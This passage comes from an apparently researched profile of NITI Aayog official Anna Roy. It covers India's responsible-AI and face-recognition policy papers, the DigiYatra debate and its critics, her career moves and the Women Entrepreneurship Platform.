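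NITI Aayog was not a neutral judge of DigiYatra, because the foundation that runs DigiYatra had approached it in 2021 for help in finding a start-up to build the central system. NITI Aayog appointed an expert committee and ran a competition with Amazon Web Services, testing entrants on 11,157 pictures of 1,000 people, many of them disguised. The draft discloses this but does not treat it as a conflict of interest.

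Even so, NITI Aayog found real gaps in DigiYatra's policy and recommended that:

- passengers opt in before DigiYatra shares their data with cab companies and other businesses
- each adult consent personally, instead of the "head of the family" consenting for a spouse or parents
- the policy state how long DigiYatra keeps each kind of data, since it allowed the operator to change the deletion settings for security reasons
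- any sharing with security agencies pass the Supreme Court's privacy test, which requires a legal basis, a legitimate aim and proportionate means
- passengers have a proper complaints process with a right of appeal
- the manual alternative remain in the long run

The draft held that the use of face recognition in general should be voluntary and that efficiency alone did not justify it. It proposed a data protection law that would bind the police and other state agencies as well as companies. Under its proposals, public bodies would publish error rates for different groups, suppliers would build in human review, and systems would return no result when their confidence was too low. But it allowed secrecy for urgent surveillance, which weakens its protections where people most need them.

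The public had until 30 November 2022 to comment. DigiYatra opened at its first three airports in December (Biometric Update, *Stalking-horse report on facial recognition in Indian airports draws arrows*), so the comments came too late to affect the launch.

### Objections to the draft

The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, wanted a much tougher paper. Jain summarises its objections, drawn up with Anupam Guha of IIT Bombay, in *Read our response to the Niti Aayog's draft discussion paper*. The main objection was to police use of face recognition, which the foundation wanted banned completely. State and city police were running at least 29 face recognition projects. The foundation argued that a data protection law would not help much, because the government's bill of that month let the government exempt whole agencies. Parliament kept such a power in the act it passed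 in 2023.

Jain's technical arguments are mixed. She is right that "explainable" face recognition would do little for someone the police wrongly arrest. Knowing that the software relied on the nose more than the ears does not tell an officer whether the match is correct. She is also right that these systems will always make unpredictable errors, but that doesn't settle whether to ban them, since guards make errors too and the draft called for published error rates and confidence thresholds. The case for a ban depends more on what the police do with a wrong match.

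Jain's estimate for DigiYatra is also rough. Bengaluru airport handled 94,330 travellers on one day in October 2022, so a 2 per cent error rate would mean about 1,886 failures if every traveller used the system. Jain considers 2 per cent optimistic, although the best one-to-one systems have lower error rates in US government tests with good photographs. She makes the simpler and stronger point that NITI Aayog had evaluated version 7.5 of the DigiYatra policy, while the public could see only version 5.2.

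The foundation also asked for a ban on emotion recognition, which is supposed to read feelings from faces. It asked for specific rules against function creep, in which a system is gradually put to purposes nobody agreed to.

Other responses were more favourable. SFLC.in, which had criticised the 2018 strategy as vague about implementation, welcomed the draft and hoped for research on applying the principles to other kinds of AI. The Data Security Council of India, an industry body, says it broadly supported the recommendations but asked for further safeguards and clarification (DSCI 2025).

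### The version of 2024

The revised paper addressed few of these objections. The draft was labelled the third paper in NITI Aayog's own series, but by June 2023 it had become a Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy study. The cover of *Adopting the Framework* (2023) says that Vidhi conducted the study with NITI Aayog funding, and a disclaimer makes Vidhi solely responsible for the findings. The April 2024 version of *Adopting the Framework* has the same disclaimer. Even so, the trade press credited the findings to NITI Aayog, as in Biometric Update's headline *Digi Yatra needs more individual control over data privacy, NITI Aayog argues*.

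The 2024 version has no section on emotion recognition, and its recommendations on law and policy include no ban on police use. The advice on explainable systems is almost word for word the same. The text on data protection is weaker. The draft had a long passage on the law India needed, including limits on state agencies. Eight months after Parliament passed the data protection act, Vidhi replaced this passage with one sentence saying that the electronics ministry "is involved in establishing the Data Protection Framework". In several recommendations, "must" became "should" or "may".

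Vidhi made small improvements in the revision, adding that rules should settle who is liable when face recognition causes harm and acknowledging that nobody had yet properly assessed whether DigiYatra improved service. But the revision was careless. It describes DigiYatra as running at only three airports, when it had reached about a dozen, and calls the programme "purely voluntary" two months after The India Forum's *Digi Yatra* (2024) drew attention to reports that airport staff were coercing or misleading passengers into enrolling. If those reports are right, most of the paper's reasoning depends on consent that was often missing.

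### Roy's part

Roy signed the acknowledgements of both 2021 papers and the November 2022 draft. The listed contributors to the writing were Rohit Satish and Tanay Mahindru for the first paper, Satish and Preeti Syal for the second, and Saurabh Thukral, Rishabh Bezbaruah and four Vidhi researchers for the 2022 draft. NITI Aayog asked the public to send comments on the enforcement draft to Roy's official email address, and comments on the face recognition draft to her by name at her division's address. She was therefore the official in charge of the work and probably approved the texts, but there is no evidence that she drafted them.

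Technology companies helped with both 2021 papers, as they had with the 2018 strategy. Roy thanks Google in both, and thanks Microsoft for enabling the legal advice behind the first.

She left few public remarks on responsible AI from these years. The agenda for a webinar on 20 May 2021 at RIS, a research institute in New Delhi, lists her on a panel about responsible AI in India. But the institute's press release, *Address AI's dangers and geo-political implications; integrate ethics in policies, say experts* (2021), lists Satish as a speaker but not Roy, so he probably took her place. The World Economic Forum's *Towards Responsible #AIforAll in India* describes NITI Aayog's plans for the principles. It includes a biography of Arunima Sarkar, a Forum official whom Roy thanks in both 2021 papers. It is unclear whether Roy helped write the piece.

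### The guidelines of 2025

The electronics ministry, not NITI Aayog, wrote the policy that followed, the *India AI Governance Guidelines* of November 2025. The guidelines also have seven principles, but the ministry adapted them from a report for the central bank on AI in finance. Both sets include fairness, accountability, safety and a form of transparency. The guidelines drop privacy as a separate principle and add "Innovation over Restraint", which favours letting developers go ahead unless there is a good reason to stop them.

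Instead of the Council for Ethics and Technology, the ministry proposed a group of senior officials to coordinate policy, a committee of experts to advise it, and an AI safety institute to do research and testing. The expert committee is closest to what Satish and Syal had in mind, though it advises only on AI, not on all digital technology. The guidelines also keep the general approach of the 2021 papers, relying mainly on existing laws and sector regulators, with no separate AI act for now. Some of this continuity may be due to Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, who chaired the drafting committee and had advised on both papers.

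## Principal Economic Adviser, 2024 to 2026

Roy became Principal Economic Adviser at NITI Aayog on 25 January 2024, when she reached the Apex Scale, the highest grade of the Indian Economic Service. According to NITI Aayog's notification of 31 January, the Appointments Committee of the Cabinet approved the promotion, which lasts "until further orders". The pay is a fixed 225,000 rupees a month.

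The government temporarily transferred an Apex post from the labour ministry to NITI Aayog for Roy, which let her take the promotion and stay there. The service has only three posts at this grade, a limit that its new rules keep (Staff News' *Indian Economic Service Rules, 2026* (2026)). The government can therefore promote an officer only when a post is vacant, and the vacancy may be in another ministry. The notification gives Roy no duties in labour policy.

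Roy and Praveen Mahto joined the service on the same day in 1992 and also reached the Apex Scale on the same day as each other. The Indian Economic Service (2026) placed Roy first and Mahto second in its seniority list for 1 January 2026.

### When her AI work ended

NITI Aayog's staff directories list the subjects that each senior officer handles. Roy's entries changed as follows:

| Directory | Title | Subjects |
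|---|---|---|
| NITI Aayog, August 2020 | Senior Adviser | Data Management and Analysis; Frontier Technology; Maharashtra |
| NITI Aayog, April 2024 | Principal Economic Adviser | Data Management and Analysis; Women Entrepreneurship Programme; Managing Urbanisation; Maharashtra; Goa |
| NITI Aayog, May 2025 | Programme Director | Data Management and Analysis; urban affairs; research |
| NITI Aayog, June 2026 | Programme Director | Data Management and Analysis; Managing Urbanisation; Research and Networking |

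The new title in 2025 did not change her rank. Her service still recorded her as Principal Economic Adviser in April 2026, and several colleagues who were Senior Advisers in 2024 had also become Programme Directors by June 2026.

The heading "Frontier Technology", which covered AI, disappeared from Roy's entry between August 2020 and April 2024. She was still handling AI in November 2022, when NITI Aayog asked the public to send comments on its face recognition draft to her. Her responsibility for AI therefore probably ended between then and April 2024.

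The directories do not list all her duties. The 2025 and 2026 entries omit the Women Entrepreneurship Platform, which she was still running. The April 2024 entry is better evidence because it lists the platform and four other subjects, but not AI.

However, a biography from WomenLift Health, an organisation that promotes women's leadership in health, gives Roy her 2024 title and describes her as head of "data management and frontier technologies". This is most likely an old text with the new title added. The most recent AI work it mentions is a draft paper on AI and ethics, and NITI Aayog had published the final version of its principles by February 2021. The same description of her job appears in *Ms. Anna Roy*, a biography on the website of SIDBI, a state-owned bank for small businesses, that dates from her years as Senior Adviser.

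### The Frontier Tech Hub

By September 2025, NITI Aayog's main AI work had moved to its Frontier Tech Hub, which studies technologies such as AI, quantum computing and biotechnology and plans how India should use them. Debjani Ghosh, a distinguished fellow at NITI Aayog, leads the hub as Chief Architect. Roy is not among the thirteen people NITI Aayog lists on the hub's team. The June 2026 directory lists one team member, Lieutenant Colonel Rahul Kher, as the officer on special duty for AI.

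On 15 September 2025 the hub launched a roadmap, *AI for Viksit Bharat*. "Viksit Bharat" ("developed India") is the government's name for its goal of making India a developed country by 2047. According to Governance Now's *NITI Aayog deploys AI to navigate the way to Viksit Bharat* (2025), the roadmap mainly aims to speed up the adoption of AI across industries and to use generative AI in research and development. NITI Aayog's chief executive, B. V. R. Subrahmanyam, presented AI as the key to 8 per cent annual growth.

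The 2018 strategy left manufacturing to the market, whereas the hub treats wider use by business as a task for policy. The hub has kept some of the older social aims, though. Alongside the roadmap, it launched a collection of more than 200 examples of technology in use in farming, healthcare, education and national security, the first three of which were also priorities in 2018. NITI Aayog promised to help 50 of the country's less developed districts and blocks (subdivisions of districts) choose and use tools from the collection.

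The electronics minister and his ministry's top civil servant took part in the launch. The ministry and NITI Aayog had been competing in 2019 to run the national AI programme, so relations between them had probably improved by then.

NITI Aayog also published roadmaps on creating jobs in an AI economy and on AI for "inclusive societal development".

### The Women Entrepreneurship Platform

Roy worked on the Women Entrepreneurship Platform (WEP) longer than on AI. The idea came out of a global business summit in Hyderabad in November 2017, and NITI Aayog launched the platform on 8 March 2018, three months before the AI strategy. IndBiz's *NITI Aayog launches Women Entrepreneurship Platform* (2018) credits Roy, then Adviser for Industry, with leading its creation.

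The platform began as a website to tell women about government support for small businesses. Central and state governments run hundreds of such schemes, and many women who qualify have never heard of them. WEP collected these schemes in one place and added mentors, contacts and services from private partners. The first partners included Facebook, the small-business bank SIDBI and several industry bodies. CRISIL, a credit rating company, offered to assess start-ups run by women, and another partner set up a $1.5 million fund for possible investments.

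Roy told the news agency ANI in a December 2025 interview that WEP was also meant to give women practical help and to address the "behavioural challenges" that keep them from seeing business as a career, according to Republic World's *WEP Expands to States, Strengthens PPP Model for Women-Led Growth*. Lokmat Times' *WEP expands to states, strengthens public-private model to boost women-led development* (2025) carried the same interview on 17 December.

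In 2022 WEP became a public-private partnership in which NITI Aayog hosts the platform and brings the partners together, while companies and foundations pay for and run much of the training. As Mission Director, Roy heads the programme and usually represents it when it signs agreements or launches new schemes. Others did much of the daily work. *Moving the Needle* (2021), NITI Aayog's report on the platform's first three years, credits three members of a dedicated WEP team and staff from the International Innovation Corps, an outside group.

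Roy told ANI that in late 2023 WEP decided it needed to work through the states. Telangana opened the first state chapter, followed by Madhya Pradesh, Goa, Haryana, Assam, Mizoram, Uttar Pradesh and Odisha. Each state designs its own version. The approach fits the view she held in 2018 that little could happen in India without the states.

WEP's main programme is called Award to Reward. It trains groups of women in one line of business at a time, and each partner adapts the course to that business. A pilot for women who run kirana stores (small neighbourhood grocery shops) shows how it works:

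1. Reliance Foundation, the charitable arm of a large Indian company, set up the pilot with WEP and hired a consultancy, MicroSave Consulting, as technical partner.
2. They chose three districts of Madhya Pradesh and enrolled 108 women.
3. Trainers held more than 175 sessions in local languages, on subjects such as budgeting, bookkeeping, finding suppliers and managing stock.
4. In July 2026 the organisers honoured five of the women at NITI Aayog and gave each a grant of 100,000 rupees (roughly $1,000).

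These details come from Reliance Foundation's *Growing role of women-led kirana stores* (2026).

In November 2024 Roy helped launch another group, for the beauty trade, with Urban Company, an app for booking home services (NITI Aayog's *Advancing Women Entrepreneurs*). She also signed an agreement with DP World, a port operator based in Dubai, for a programme called We Rise. According to Indian Masterminds' *NITI Aayog’s WEP and DP World Launch ‘We Rise’*, the programme was to help 100 small and medium-sized firms run by women sell abroad, partly through Bharat Mart, a trade centre in Dubai. We Rise ended in June 2026 with an award for ten entrepreneurs (Odisha Diary's *DP WORLD AND NITI AAYOG HONOUR TOP 10 WOMEN ENTREPENEURS*, 2026).

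### How well the platform works

Roy has said that WEP had more than 98,500 registered users in December 2025 and that it gave access to more than 800 government schemes by June 2026.

Both numbers measure reach. A woman who registers counts as one user whether she gets a loan and hires ten people or never visits the site again. The figures would be more informative if WEP also published how many users applied for a scheme, how many received money and how many were still in business two years later.

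The training programmes are easier to judge because they are small and have a clear start and end, but the published results have the same weakness. Reliance Foundation reports the number of women, sessions and hours, but not whether the shops' sales or profits changed. Higher sales alone would not show that a course worked, since women who volunteer for a long course may be more ambitious than their neighbours and might have done better anyway. If more women apply than a course can take, WEP could choose among suitable applicants by lottery and compare the two groups a year later. This would cost little, and WEP would learn which partners' courses deserve a larger budget.

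Roy told ANI in December 2025 that women's share of Indian business was still "not really at the desirable level" after more than seven years of WEP and other initiatives. A programme of this size could help many of its users without visibly changing the national figures, so the low share does not show that WEP failed, but it makes her description of WEP as a "time tested" model hard to assess.

### "AI is just a route"

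Through WEP, Roy kept a role in AI after she lost responsibility for it at NITI Aayog. The electronics ministry asked WEP to run AI by Her, a contest for women building AI products and one of three challenges linked to the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026. The ministry and the IndiaAI Mission then approved an accelerator, a short programme of training and support for young companies, which WEP would run under Award to Reward. It was to take the top 150 from AI by Her and the women founders from AI for All, another of the three challenges.

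Roy explained these plans to ANI on 3 June 2026, at the launch of an accelerator for women in technology. The interview appears in the Tribune's *AI solutions should be harnessed to address challenges in farm, health, education* (2026). She said that "AI is just a route" and that it "needs to be linked to the ground challenges". She named farming, health and education as fields where people struggle to access services, and said that founders who used AI to solve those problems would find a market.

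Roy sounds more optimistic about the market here than in 2018, when she said the government could not depend on private motives to bring AI to such sectors. The two views are compatible if the government is the customer. For example, a company with software that reads chest X-rays may earn little from poor patients, but it could sell to a state health department that runs hundreds of clinics. Roy did not make this argument in the interview. Without a public buyer, a founder who follows her advice may build a product that people badly need but cannot afford.

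She also said that women entrepreneurs lack knowledge more than they lack finance. In her view, a firm with a good business model, the right contacts and access to customers can raise money, and government loan schemes already help.

This is plausible for the technology founders at the event, who can look for investors once they have a working product and some customers. It is less convincing for a shopkeeper who needs money to buy stock before she can show a lender any sales. Contacts and finance are also hard to separate, because people often borrow from, or through, someone they know. Roy's view favours what WEP offers, which is mostly information, training and introductions. She may have learned this from running the platform, but she gave no supporting figures.

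### Retirement date

Central government officers normally retire at the end of the month in which they turn 60. Roy's record sheet, the Indian Economic Service's *Ms. Anna Roy*, gives her retirement date as 31 August 2026. It lists her as in post, but it was last updated on 15 April 2026, so it doesn't show whether she stayed on after August.

Her latest known public appearance was in July 2026, at the award ceremony for kirana store owners, which she attended as Mission Director of WEP and a Programme Director at NITI Aayog. No order releasing her from the post, extending her term or giving her a new appointment has come to light.

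A change at this level usually produces an official order. In June 2026, for instance, an order promoted Yogita Swaroop to the Apex Scale and named Praveen Mahto as the officer she was replacing (Indian Economic Service, 2026). An order filling Roy's post might not mention NITI Aayog, because the post was on loan from the labour ministry and could return there.

Retiring from the Indian Economic Service would not necessarily end Roy's work at NITI Aayog. In June 2026 its Programme Director for security was K. Narayanan, a retired major general listed in the directory as a senior consultant. Roy could therefore have retired on 31 August and kept the same title, whether or not she kept responsibility for WEP.
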